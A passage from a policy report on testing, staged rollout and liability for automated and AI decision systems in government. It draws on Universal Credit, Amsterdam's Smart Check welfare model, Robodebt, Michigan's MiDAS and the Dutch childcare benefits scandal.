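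These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, a national authority will be able to let a system start before its compliance check is complete, but only for exceptional reasons such as protecting public security or people's lives and health.

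Britain has no general AI law. Central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in important decisions or in dealing with the public, but no outside body has to test those tools first. Australia also relies mostly on policy, under which federal agencies assess the risks of their own AI. Its government promised in 2023 to develop a legal framework for automated decisions, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. New South Wales has its own assessment framework, and a central body reviews the riskiest projects.

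| Rules | Main check before use | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies: M-25-21 | Testing, impact assessment and a review that may be internal | The agency's chief AI officer |
| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 for benefit decisions | The provider's own compliance check and the public body's assessment of effects on rights | A national authority can postpone the compliance check in exceptional cases |
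| Britain: transparency records | Testing as the department sees fit | The department decides, within central guidance |
| Australia: federal AI policy | The agency's own risk assessment | The agency decides, within the policy |

Medical AI faces stricter checks than a model that flags benefit claimants for fraud, which does not need outside approval. In Britain and the EU, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, and an approved outside organisation must assess the riskier devices before anyone can sell them. Some of the tools in the NHS rollout may therefore need this approval.

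### Objections to stronger assurance

Assurance usually costs much less than a serious failure. The undelivered PwC report cost less than A$1 million, while the government refunded A$746 million to people affected by Robodebt. An independent legal opinion in 2015 would have cost even less and would probably have stopped the scheme. The Queensland Audit Office found that the state had spent about A$138 million on three projects it later cancelled, and argued that leaders should feel able to stop failing projects earlier.

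These comparisons leave out the reviews that find nothing useful. *Change the nature of what is to be governed* argues that official project rules add work and complexity without improving results, and that Novopay's leaders broadly followed those rules. The Ministerial Inquiry into the Novopay Project disagreed that they had, because the project lacked the continuous independent review that Cabinet required. Both accounts suggest that adding reviewers does little good unless someone has to act on their findings.

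Stronger assurance would sometimes delay useful systems. An approver that lets through a harmful system can expect public criticism, while people who go without help because of a delay may never know the reason. A government could reduce this bias toward delay by giving the approver a date for its decision, as the FDA has, and by publishing estimates of the harm from waiting. The approver could also allow a limited launch while it waits for more evidence. Where a new system replaces one that still works, as Novopay did, keeping the old one available makes a short delay much less harmful.

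Reviewers paid from a project's budget have a reason to please its leaders, particularly if they hope for more work. PwC's experience in New Zealand and Australia shows that an adviser can easily become part of the project. A central body could choose and pay the reviewers instead, and forbid them from taking other work on the same project. That would not guarantee independence. The State Services Commission did not depend on the Ministry of Education for money, but its monitor still became too involved in getting Novopay finished.

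The democratic objection is harder to answer. Voters choose ministers to carry out policies, and officials who dislike a policy could block it by repeatedly asking for more tests. A regulator with the legal power to refuse a launch would need clear criteria, set by the legislature, for judging whether a system works and is lawful. It should have no say over whether the policy is a good idea. Even then, deciding how many false positives are acceptable is partly a political judgement.

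For most public systems, this is a reason to let ministers override the assurers openly instead of giving the assurers a veto. Assurance also helps elected politicians control their officials. New Zealand's ministers approved Novopay on the basis of a misleading paper, while Stanford was able to turn down a request for more money after asking for the actual review. Ministers should at least read a warning before overriding it, and Parliament should be able to read it too. Ministers would probably resist publishing such warnings before an election, because their opponents would quote them in the campaign.

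## Testing and staged rollout

Outside assessors can judge a system only on the evidence collected about it. Tests before launch provide some of this evidence, but some faults appear only when many people use the system. A staged rollout extends the system to more people in steps, and each step depends on the results of the previous one.

### What an AI system needs before and after go-live

The department first has to test the model on its own past cases, once staff have established the right answer for each, because the supplier may have measured accuracy on another country's benefit claimants or on scans from hospitals with different equipment. Old decisions are an imperfect guide to the right answers. If caseworkers investigated one group more than others, they will have found more mistakes in that group, and a model trained on their decisions will probably flag it more often.

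Testers then count errors separately for each group, because a low overall error rate can hide a high rate in one group. Suppose a model wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants overall, but 12% of those born abroad, who make up a tenth of the total. The rate for everyone else is about 3%, so honest claimants born abroad are almost four times as likely to be flagged.

Many models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which staff will act. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital might accept many false alarms from a tool that looks for lung cancer, because missing a tumour is worse than ordering another scan. A welfare department has less excuse for a low threshold if it stops people's payments while it investigates their claims.

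Staff who check flagged cases need time, the original documents and the authority to disagree with the model. Managers can test the checks by including cases they know the model has flagged wrongly and counting how many the staff clear. People also need a clear explanation of the decision and a way to appeal to a person who can correct it. A low number of appeals does not prove that a model is accurate, since many people never appeal.

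Testing should continue after launch, because claimants' circumstances change and suppliers update their models. The team should keep a fixed set of test cases and run each new version of the model on them before it handles real cases. It should also check a random sample of the cases the model did not flag, since any mistakes the model missed there would otherwise go unnoticed.

### How long the tests take

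Reviewing false positives can take longer than building the model. Suppose a department receives 500,000 claims, of which 2%, or 10,000, are wrong. A model that catches 80% of the wrong claims and mistakenly flags 5% of the other 490,000 will flag:

- 10,000 × 0.80 = 8,000 wrong claims
- 490,000 × 0.05 = 24,500 correct claims

Three-quarters of the 32,500 people flagged are therefore innocent. If staff can check 500 cases a week, an innocent person at the end of the queue will wait 65 weeks.

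The department could hire more staff or raise the threshold. If a higher threshold caught 60% of the wrong claims and flagged 1% of the correct ones, staff would have 10,900 cases to check, which would take about 22 weeks, and the department would miss another 2,000 wrong claims. It can learn much of this before a national launch. In one week, staff could check a random sample of 500 flagged cases and estimate the share of flagged people who are innocent to within about four percentage points.

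Rare harm takes much longer to measure. Suppose a hospital tries software that drafts patients' take-home summaries, and doctors find no serious error in 3,000 of them. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no error in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is close to 3/n. With 3,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

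The hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error to rule out a serious error rate of 1 in 10,000. At 250 cases a week, that would take 120 weeks. If one error appeared, it would need about 47,000 cases with no second error to reach the same conclusion. These figures assume that doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the hospital would need twice as many cases.

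A staged rollout can shorten the wait. After 12 weeks and 3,000 cases without a serious error, the health service could extend the trial to ten hospitals and handle 2,500 cases a week. The other 27,000 cases would then take about 11 weeks. The extension would expose more patients to any remaining fault, but the first stage would already have shown that a common fault was unlikely.

### Universal Credit's first launch date

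Britain first tried to introduce Universal Credit, a large benefit system, to a political timetable, then started again in small steps. Universal Credit replaced six benefits for working-age people in and out of work. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) announced the reform in November 2010 and expected to finish it within seven years.

| Step | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
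| First pilot | Four sites and many types of claimant, April 2013 | One site and only the simplest claims, April 2013 |
| New claims throughout the country | From October 2013 | End of 2018 |
| Number of claimants in early 2014 | Almost 1 million | Fewer than 5,000 |
| Everyone moved from the old benefits | October 2017 | Final cases expected during 2026 |

DWP could not explain to auditors why it had chosen to launch in October 2013, according to the National Audit Office's *Universal Credit* (2013). DWP expected that its usual method, in which programmers start work after officials have settled the rules, would lead to a launch in April 2015, a month before the next general election. It chose the agile method to save time, although it had never used that method on a project of this size.

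Those involved disagree about who wanted the earlier date. *From disaster to completion* (Timmins, 2026) reports that Iain Duncan Smith, then work and pensions secretary, insisted that civil servants had given him the timetable. But his adviser, Stephen Brien, said the new benefit had to start before the end of the parliament "to make it irreversible". A senior official recalled that when people told Duncan Smith the work might take eight to ten years, he would reply, "but we haven't got eight to 10 years".

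Brien supported the reform and had no obvious reason to invent a political motive for its timetable. Duncan Smith may also be right, since officials who know what a minister wants may propose the date themselves. In September 2013 Duncan Smith told MPs he intended to close two of the old benefits "well before the election", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 5th September 2013* (2013). He also said DWP needed to take its time so that the system worked properly.

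The evidence for an electoral deadline is therefore stronger here than for the NHS programme. The motive seems to have been more to stop a future government from cancelling the reform than to win credit for it. However, the election explains only part of the delay. DWP's usual method would have added 18 months, but the new benefit took five more years to reach every jobcentre. David Freud, later a minister on the project, had written in 2007 that a new benefit system would take at least eight years, which was about right counting from 2010.

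### The reset and the 24 claimants

In January 2013 the Major Projects Authority, which reviewed large government projects, spent two weeks examining Universal Credit. Tom Loosemore, who led a visit to the developers, told Timmins (2016) that some people burst into tears with relief that they could tell someone what was happening. A supplier's employee warned that the system was too insecure to put online. According to Timmins, the Authority's head, David Pitchford, recommended considering whether to close the programme if the Department for Work and Pensions could not fix the problems with its progress.

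The government stopped funding development in February and "reset" the programme, which meant starting most of it again. The reviewers' main concerns had been raised before. The National Audit Office found that DWP had not fully carried out two-thirds of the recommendations it received in 2012 from the Authority and its own internal auditors.

DWP still opened its pilot that April, but only to single, childless, unemployed people with simple claims. Staff worked out claimants' income by hand because the software could not do so reliably. These restrictions limited the harm from faults, but they also prevented the pilot from testing most of what a national system would need to do. By late 2012 DWP had largely stopped developing the national system to get short-term software ready for the pilot's April deadline.

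After the reset, DWP extended the original software slowly while a new team built a replacement. In November 2014 the replacement opened in part of Sutton, in south London, with 24 claimants and more than 100 people monitoring them and the software. DWP added couples, families and other jobcentres in turn. The new system took three years to reach a quarter of jobcentres, then another nine months to reach the rest.

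Running two systems was expensive. DWP spent £837 million on the original one before closing it to new claims in December 2017, according to the National Audit Office's *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018). But it taught staff how claimants would respond to the new benefit. The audit office's *Universal Credit progress update* had concluded that the slower timetable and the two systems reduced the risk of failure, at significant cost.

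The slow rollout proved its value in 2020, when DWP received 2.4 million new claims between 1 March and 26 May as the COVID-19 pandemic closed businesses. The website slowed at times but never crashed. Fraud and error rose because DWP had relaxed some checks to pay people quickly.

### Hardship during the slow rollout

Rolling out the system slowly did not prevent serious harm to claimants. In 2017 DWP paid about 113,000 new claims late, roughly a quarter of the total, and these claimants waited an extra four weeks on average. Even those paid on time waited six weeks for their first payment, because of the benefit's design and a further week the Treasury had added to save money. Some tenants fell behind with their rent, and food bank use rose in at least some areas.

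DWP maintained that because claimants could ask for an advance, they should not suffer hardship. The National Audit Office found that this belief had led DWP to dismiss evidence of hardship from charities, landlords and councils. DWP's own survey found that four in ten claimants on the new system were having financial difficulties, though the auditors gave no comparable figure for the old benefits.

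The rollout had stages but apparently no rule for stopping it if payments were late or claimants faced hardship. DWP slowed it three times between July 2016 and June 2018, mainly to fit in policy changes. At the start of 2017, DWP was paying only 55% of new claims on time. If it had agreed not to add jobcentres until that figure reached, say, 90%, it would have had to pause. The figure rose to 80% by the end of the year, but the National Audit Office later found in *Universal Credit getting to first payment* that 105,000 new claims had still waited around 11 weeks or more for full payment.

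Parliament imposed a firmer limit on the next step, moving people who were still on the old benefits. The 2017 election had slowed the project by leaving Theresa May's government without a majority. In 2019 the government could not get the full legislation through, so it accepted a cap of 10,000 people and had to ask Parliament before moving more. Parliament did not lift the cap until July 2022, partly because the pandemic had interrupted the work.

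The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested its letters and procedures on 1,848 claimants in 2022 before sending large numbers of notices telling households to claim Universal Credit in place of their old benefits. It had assumed that 3% of households would fail to claim after receiving a notice. The National Audit Office's *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024) found that, by December 2023, 21% of closed cases were households that had lost their old benefit without claiming the new one. Nearly all of these households had received only tax credits, a supplement to family incomes. DWP raised its forecast of the share of tax-credit-only households that would not claim to 26% and continued the rollout.

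Many people never claimed. Some no longer qualified, for example because they had savings of £16,000 or more, and others had little to gain, but neither DWP nor the advice organisations could fully explain why so many did not claim. The low number of complaints reassured DWP, but a committee of UK MPs replied in a report that 20 complaints in nine months did not prove all was well. Timmins judges that the later transfers went much better than expected, and credits monthly meetings at which charities and landlords told DWP about problems early.

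DWP protected people's incomes when they transferred, but that protection shrinks as benefit rates rise. In October 2026 a minister said the government had not assessed how many people might be worse off in real terms after moving, according to UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2026).

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a welfare model, in stages and dropped it when the live results were poor. The model scored new applications using 15 pieces of information, none of which directly stated an applicant's sex or ethnic background. Any application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more genuine problems among them and avoid bias.

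Amsterdam gave journalists the code for its welfare fraud model and ran their tests on its own data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the results. In the first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The original model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship on three measures, but on a fourth it was biased against Dutch citizens:

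| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

These figures imply that investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data worth investigating, and 47% of the Dutch ones. Biased judgements by investigators may explain part of this difference. When groups differ like this, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear a similar share of needless investigations.

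To narrow the gap in wrongful flags between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the others. It did the reverse among applicants who had not. That gap almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and chose cases better than staff did.

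The live pilot, from June to August 2023, contradicted both claims. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than other applicants, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations increased, but investigators were hardly more likely to find a real problem. The city abandoned the project in late November. According to a joint investigation reproduced by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Amsterdam had followed emerging best practice and spent a vast amount of time and money.

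Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but in ordinary use staff had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have cut the number of investigations, but the reason the bias reversed is less clear. The city used the model for every application, which left none screened by staff for comparison and made the result harder to interpret. It also could not exactly reproduce some earlier results, so the precise percentages are uncertain.

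The pilot still limited the harm to three months of applications in one city. It was also easy to abandon, because Amsterdam had not promised a launch and had said it would decide after the pilot whether the method was better for residents.

### Britain's AI Exemplars and the dropped prototypes

Britain has recently been testing many AI tools at once. The guidance page *AI Exemplars programme* describes projects the government selected as the best opportunities for "rapidly using AI" in public services. The health projects include tools that draft hospital discharge summaries, predict demand in emergency departments and help clinicians find lung cancer on scans. The tax authority is testing a tool for choosing which people and businesses to investigate.

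The Government Digital Service, which supports the projects, reviewed them after about a year in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026). It found that departments could run pilots, but extending them was slow and expensive. Teams struggled to show early benefits, buy what they needed and prepare their data, and departments repeatedly did similar work in parallel. The government therefore decided to support fewer, larger projects.

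This could give each project enough specialists and test cases. But a large project, particularly one that carries the Prime Minister's name, is harder to abandon than a pilot. The review's main figures also measure use, not accuracy. For example, probation officers have used AI to summarise more than 150,000 meetings, but that figure does not measure how often the summaries left out something important.

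No DWP project appears on the list. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that at least six AI prototypes for the welfare system had been dropped, including tools for jobcentres and for speeding up disability payments. Officials had found such tools difficult to make reliable and test thoroughly. Dropping a weak prototype is a sign that testing works. If departments published their reasons for dropping prototypes, others could avoid repeating the same experiments.

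### A staged plan with stop rules

A government could use five stages to introduce a model that flags welfare claims. The limits below are examples, and a department would have to set its own based on how much harm a mistake could do.

| Stage | People affected | Main evidence | Example of a stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | None | Errors by group on local data | The model flags more than 5% of correct claims in any group |
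| Silent trial: staff decide new claims without seeing the scores | None | Errors on current claims | The model performs worse than staff |
| Small live trial | 3,000, with a person checking every flag before acting | Serious errors, delays and appeals | Any serious error, or flagged cases waiting over four weeks |
| Several regions | 30,000 | Rarer errors and groups missing from the small trial | Any earlier limit, or a clear gap between groups |
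| Whole country | Everyone | Random checks and tests after every update | Any earlier limit: return to the previous version or process |

If the small trial handles 250 people a week and the regional stage 2,500, the two stages together take 24 weeks. The silent trial adds three months, which brings the total to between eight and nine months, plus the work on past cases and any pauses. A minister who has promised a national launch within six months would have to skip part of the plan.

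A stop rule must allow for chance. Suppose the limit is a false positive rate of 5% and testers have checked 1,800 correct claims. If the model flags 4.0% of them, the true rate is probably below the limit, and if it flags 6.2%, the true rate is probably above it. Between those figures the result is inconclusive, so the rule should specify in advance whether the department waits for more cases or goes ahead, and it should wait if the system can stop someone's income.

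The rollout should halt automatically when a result breaks a limit, so that someone has to justify restarting it. The service manager should also be able to pause it immediately. A person who did not choose the launch date should then decide whether it may continue. People told Timmins that Universal Credit's programme board worked best when its chair was neither a civil servant nor a minister. Howard Shiplee, the official in charge in 2013, had asked how he could chair a meeting that questioned his own plans.

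An independent chair still needs support from someone with power over money or the law. The Treasury could release funds for each stage only after seeing the results of the previous one, much as the government stopped Universal Credit's development money in 2013. Parliament is better suited to approving steps that are hard to reverse, as it did with the 10,000 cap, but that cap limited numbers and set no standard for errors or hardship. Ministers could openly override a stop rule, as they could an assurer's warning.

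To stop a rollout, a department also needs a working process to return to. By June 2018, when only about 10% of the eventual claimants were using Universal Credit, the National Audit Office thought DWP had no realistic alternative to continuing with it, because returning to the old benefits would be complex and expensive. A department should therefore keep the old process working until the new one has passed its last stage, even though running both costs more.

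### Objections to pilots

Governments can ignore a pilot's results. Nobody properly evaluated Robodebt's pilots before its online launch, and DWP responded to the unexpected number of lost claimants by changing its forecast. Publishing the limits for acceptable results before the pilot, and the results afterwards, would make this harder to hide. A determined minister could still go ahead, but would have to explain why a result outside those limits was now acceptable.

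Pilots may also be unrepresentative. Early studies found that people on Universal Credit were four percentage points more likely to find work within six months than those on the old unemployment benefit. But the people studied had fairly simple needs, and DWP had spent more on helping them than it could afford for everyone. The auditors doubted the result would apply nationally. Choosing areas at random and including difficult cases before the final stage would help. If a group is small, testers should include more of its members, because a random sample may contain too few to measure their error rate.

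Delaying a new system can also lose people money if it would pay them more than the old one. In 2022 the government postponed moving 600,000 people from an older sickness benefit to Universal Credit until 2028. It did so to save nearly £1 billion, not to carry out more tests. The National Audit Office reports that DWP expected 51% of such claimants to be better off on Universal Credit, by about £130 a month on average. The government later brought the date forward, with the last notices due by the end of December 2025, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Universal Credit*.

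The government could let people who would clearly gain from a new benefit volunteer early, or pay them the difference once they transfer. Those sickness claimants could volunteer, but if they did, they lost the protection against a drop in income that DWP gave to people it moved itself. Offering volunteers the same protection would have made the wait fairer. An honest claimant, however, gains nothing from being in a fraud model's pilot. The department should keep paying claimants while it checks their claims, and repay any money it wrongly withholds.

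## Liability for harm

Even a careful rollout will harm some people. Liability is a legal duty to compensate them. It might also make ministers, officials and suppliers more careful before a system launches, but only if they expect to bear the cost.

| Who might pay | Usual legal route | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|
| The state | A claim for the return of money, or for damages | State immunity, short time limits, and doubt that the state owed a duty of care |
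| The supplier | The department's claim under the contract, or the victim's claim over a defective product | Caps in the contract, and rules that exclude purely financial losses |
| An official | A claim for deliberate or reckless abuse of power | Proof of the official's state of mind, and personal immunity |

State immunity is the rule that people cannot sue a government without its consent. Most democracies have given up much of this immunity but often keep it for some claims. Australians can generally sue their federal government, the Commonwealth, much as they would sue a company. In the Robodebt case, it was difficult to find a legal wrong that covered more than the money taken.

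### Robodebt's two settlements

Six people sued the Commonwealth in November 2019 on behalf of about 648,000 others. They argued that the government had been unjustly enriched by money it had no right to collect, and that it had been negligent. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge thought the unjust enrichment claim had good prospects for people who had repaid false debts. He thought the negligence claim was weak because he doubted that the government owed benefit claimants a duty of care.

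When the two sides settled, the government had already refunded A$707.9 million of the roughly A$751 million it had collected. Most of the remaining dispute was therefore about interest. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including A$8.4 million for legal costs. About 394,000 people shared the rest, or roughly A$260 each. Another 52,000 people who had received false debts but never paid them got nothing.

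The judge wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. Without such evidence, the claimants could not prove misfeasance in public office, the main Australian claim for abuse of power. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, sets out what the claim requires. A public officer must exceed their powers while claiming to do their job, and must know or not care that they are exceeding them. The officer must also know that the act is likely to hurt someone, or not care about the risk, and the act must cause damage.

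Incompetence, however serious, is not enough to establish misfeasance in public office. Mondaq's *Federal Court confirms high bar for misfeasance in public office* (2020) describes a class action against Australian ministers and department heads that failed because speculation about an officer's state of mind does not prove bad faith.

The position changed when the Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two people covered by the first settlement applied to appeal against it so that they could add a misfeasance claim. The claim concerned five senior officials and no ministers. The government settled a year later, before the appeal was heard, so no court decided whether the officials had committed misfeasance. Beach, the judge who approved the new settlement in June 2026, thought that if the claimants had proved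 misfeasance, it would have been easy to hold the Commonwealth responsible for its officials' acts. Taxpayers can therefore end up paying compensation even for officials' deliberate wrongdoing.

The new settlement costs up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People whose money the government took for a false debt can usually choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. Most others with a false debt can get A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Some relatives of people whose deaths were linked to a false debt can also claim.

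Robodebt victims had to register for a share of the settlement, which they had not needed to do in 2021. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered, fewer than a third of the 433,000 who had received false debts. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

SBS News reports that Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to combine the two settlements with A$1.76 billion in false debts that the government refunded or cancelled. If so, almost three-quarters of that total is money the government was never entitled to.

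### MiDAS and the Bauserman case

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling unemployment claims in October 2013. Like Robodebt, it followed fixed rules. If someone did not return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the software found that they had committed fraud. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), no human took part in that decision.

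Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people by 2015 and that its error rate reached 93%. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. Carr traces the project to the state's financial trouble after the 2008 crisis, when the unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Michigan elected a governor in November 2014, but nothing in Carr's account suggests that the election determined the launch date.

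Grant Bauserman's case was typical. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had done nothing wrong, and later returned his money. Bauserman and others sued for damages, arguing that the state had taken their property without a fair hearing.

An appeals court threw out the case in 2017 because it thought the plaintiffs had sued too late. Michigan's Supreme Court partly reversed that decision in 2019. It ruled that the six-month time limit ran from the day the state first took someone's property, which saved Bauserman's claim but excluded many others.

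The state then argued that nobody could claim damages from it for a breach of the Michigan constitution. Four of the seven judges disagreed in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). They held that people can claim such damages unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenting judges objected that only the legislature should create new grounds for suing the state. The third would have kept an older test that weighed several factors, and thought these claimants failed it. According to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, the court ruled in a separate opinion that governmental immunity is not a defence to such claims.

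This ruling applies only in Michigan. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) notes that the US Supreme Court had just made it almost impossible to claim damages directly under the federal constitution unless Congress has allowed it. Someone harmed by a federal system, such as Medicare's AI-assisted approval trial, would usually have to sue under another law.

Michigan settled for $20 million in October 2022. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024, with payments due by the end of March. About 3,000 people, fewer than 8% of those wrongly accused, shared the money, which comes to up to $6,700 each before legal fees. The state had separately reimbursed people for money it had wrongly taken.

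### Suppliers and officials

Some MiDAS claimants also sued three contractors and 19 agency staff members in federal court. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said that two of the contractors, CSG Government Solutions and FAST Enterprises, had played key roles in developing the system. The claimants dropped their case against the contractors in January 2024 as part of a settlement, according to *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024).

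The claims against staff failed. American officials have qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they broke law that was already clearly established. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, considered the claims against the last two supervisors. It found that no earlier case had made clear that the notices they were accused of helping to produce were unconstitutional, because the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. The court did not decide whether the notices were unconstitutional.

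This rule fits new technology poorly, because the first people harmed by a new kind of system are the least likely to find an earlier case like theirs. But the same court had ruled in 2019 that automation by itself made no difference, so an official who cuts off someone's current benefits without a hearing can be liable even if a computer made the decision.

Departments have a more direct claim against suppliers under their contracts, which usually cap what the supplier can owe, often at a multiple of its fees. Even with a generous cap, a department may struggle to recover money if it changed its requirements or failed to meet its own obligations. When Accenture left the NHS programme, it paid a small fraction of what the programme's head had threatened to charge, and Oregon settled with Oracle without a trial. Claimants are not parties to these contracts, so any money recovered goes to the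 government first.

A supplier would also not normally be liable for carrying out a department's unlawful instruction. Robodebt's main fault was an instruction of this kind.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It demanded that they repay whole years of childcare benefit, often over small paperwork errors. From 2013 it also used a model trained on past cases to help choose which applications staff should check.

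Parents could appeal, but the highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Most compensation therefore came from special schemes that the government and parliament created. In December 2020, days after a parliamentary inquiry condemned the parents' treatment, the government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000.

The flat sum spared parents from proving every loss. Those who had lost more than that needed an individual assessment, and in 2025 many were still waiting for theirs to be completed. The total cost has reached several billion euros.

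### Who was in office when the bill arrived

These cases allow a rough test of whether liability deters haste:

| Payment | When the harm occurred | When people were paid | In office during the harm | In office at payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt refunds | 2015 to 2019 | Mostly 2020 | Coalition | Coalition |
| Robodebt, first settlement | 2015 to 2019 | 2022 | Coalition | Coalition until May 2022, then Labor |
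| Robodebt, further settlement | 2015 to 2019 | From October 2026 into 2028 | Coalition | Labor at the start |
| MiDAS, Bauserman settlement | 2013 to 2015 | Early 2024 | Governor Rick Snyder, Republican | Governor Gretchen Whitmer, Democrat |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Mid-2000s to 2019 | Mostly since 2021 | Jan Peter Balkenende until 2010, then Mark Rutte | Rutte until 2024, then his successors |

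In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects Gordon Legal, the law firm running the settlement scheme, to finish the fixed payments by March 2027 and start paying individual claims in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2015 could therefore wait 13 years for full compensation. Australians voted in four federal elections between the start of Robodebt and the approval of the further settlement. Michigan elected a governor three times between the launch of MiDAS and the Bauserman payments. If a minister has a 60% chance of remaining in office after each election, the chance of remaining after three is 0.6³, or about 22%.

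The gap between deployment and compensation does not always protect the people responsible. Scott Morrison took Robodebt to Cabinet as a minister in 2015 and was Prime Minister when the government refunded the money in 2020. Mark Rutte was in office for most of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and for the first large payments. His government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but his party came first in the election two months later and he stayed on as Prime Minister. A minister who remembers that result may not be very worried about compensation, even if it comes due while they are still in office.

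A later government can claim credit for paying. Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, presented the further settlement as evidence of Labor's commitment to the victims and blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies" of the previous government. In Michigan, the attorney general, Dana Nessel, had criticised the unemployment agency in her 2018 campaign. Michigan Public (2022) reports that once in office she took the state's case against the claimants to the Supreme Court. She announced the settlement less than three weeks before the November 2022 election, when she was standing for re-election. The July ruling and the need for the legislature to approve the money are enough to explain that date, though it was also convenient for her campaign.

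Michigan offers a more direct test of deterrence because the same agency later faced a similar complaint. A 2022 lawsuit alleged that the agency had asked people to repay pandemic benefits before deciding whether they had appealed in time. It had taken Bauserman's tax refund in much the same way seven years earlier and had been fighting his lawsuit ever since. The pandemic brought enough claims to strain any agency, but seven years of litigation had evidently not made this one careful enough, perhaps because it had not yet paid any damages.

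### What the new EU rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) updates a 1985 law that makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. It makes clear that software, including AI and programs that customers use over the internet, is a product, and it treats the developer as the manufacturer. It also covers products that a business supplies for a publicly funded service. The new rules cover only products that a business first supplies or brings into use after 9 December 2026, so most systems that governments already use will stay under the old rules.

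The victim still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, and only some kinds of harm count:

| Example | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A defective diagnostic tool misses a tumour, and the cancer spreads | Yes, as personal injury |
| Defective software permanently deletes a person's private files | Yes, as destruction of data |
| A system wrongly stops a benefit, and the claimant falls behind with the rent | No, the loss is purely financial |
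| The same claimant develops a medically recognised depression | Possibly, for the illness and the losses it causes |
| A fraud model wrongly flags one nationality more often | No, not for discrimination alone |

The directive will therefore help patients much more than benefit claimants. Most people affected by Robodebt or MiDAS would have had no claim under it for the money they lost. It also targets businesses that supply products, so it probably does not cover a system that a department builds for itself. Where it does apply, a liability cap in the supplier's contract with the government does not limit what the supplier owes the injured person.

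Claimants with purely financial losses have to rely on national law. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made some of those claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful result. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

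### Ways to shorten the gap

Automatic repayment is the quickest remedy for money wrongly taken or withheld. Once a department finds an error, it uses its own records to repay everyone affected, with interest, whether or not they complain. Australia refunded most of the Robodebt money within about a year of ending the scheme, and about 381,000 people eventually got refunds. Only a third of that number registered for the further settlement. Running that settlement may cost up to A$60 million, or A$480 for each registered claimant, so a small flat payment added to each refund would probably have been better value. But automatic repayment cannot determine compensation for an eviction or an illness, and it does not begin until someone admits the error.

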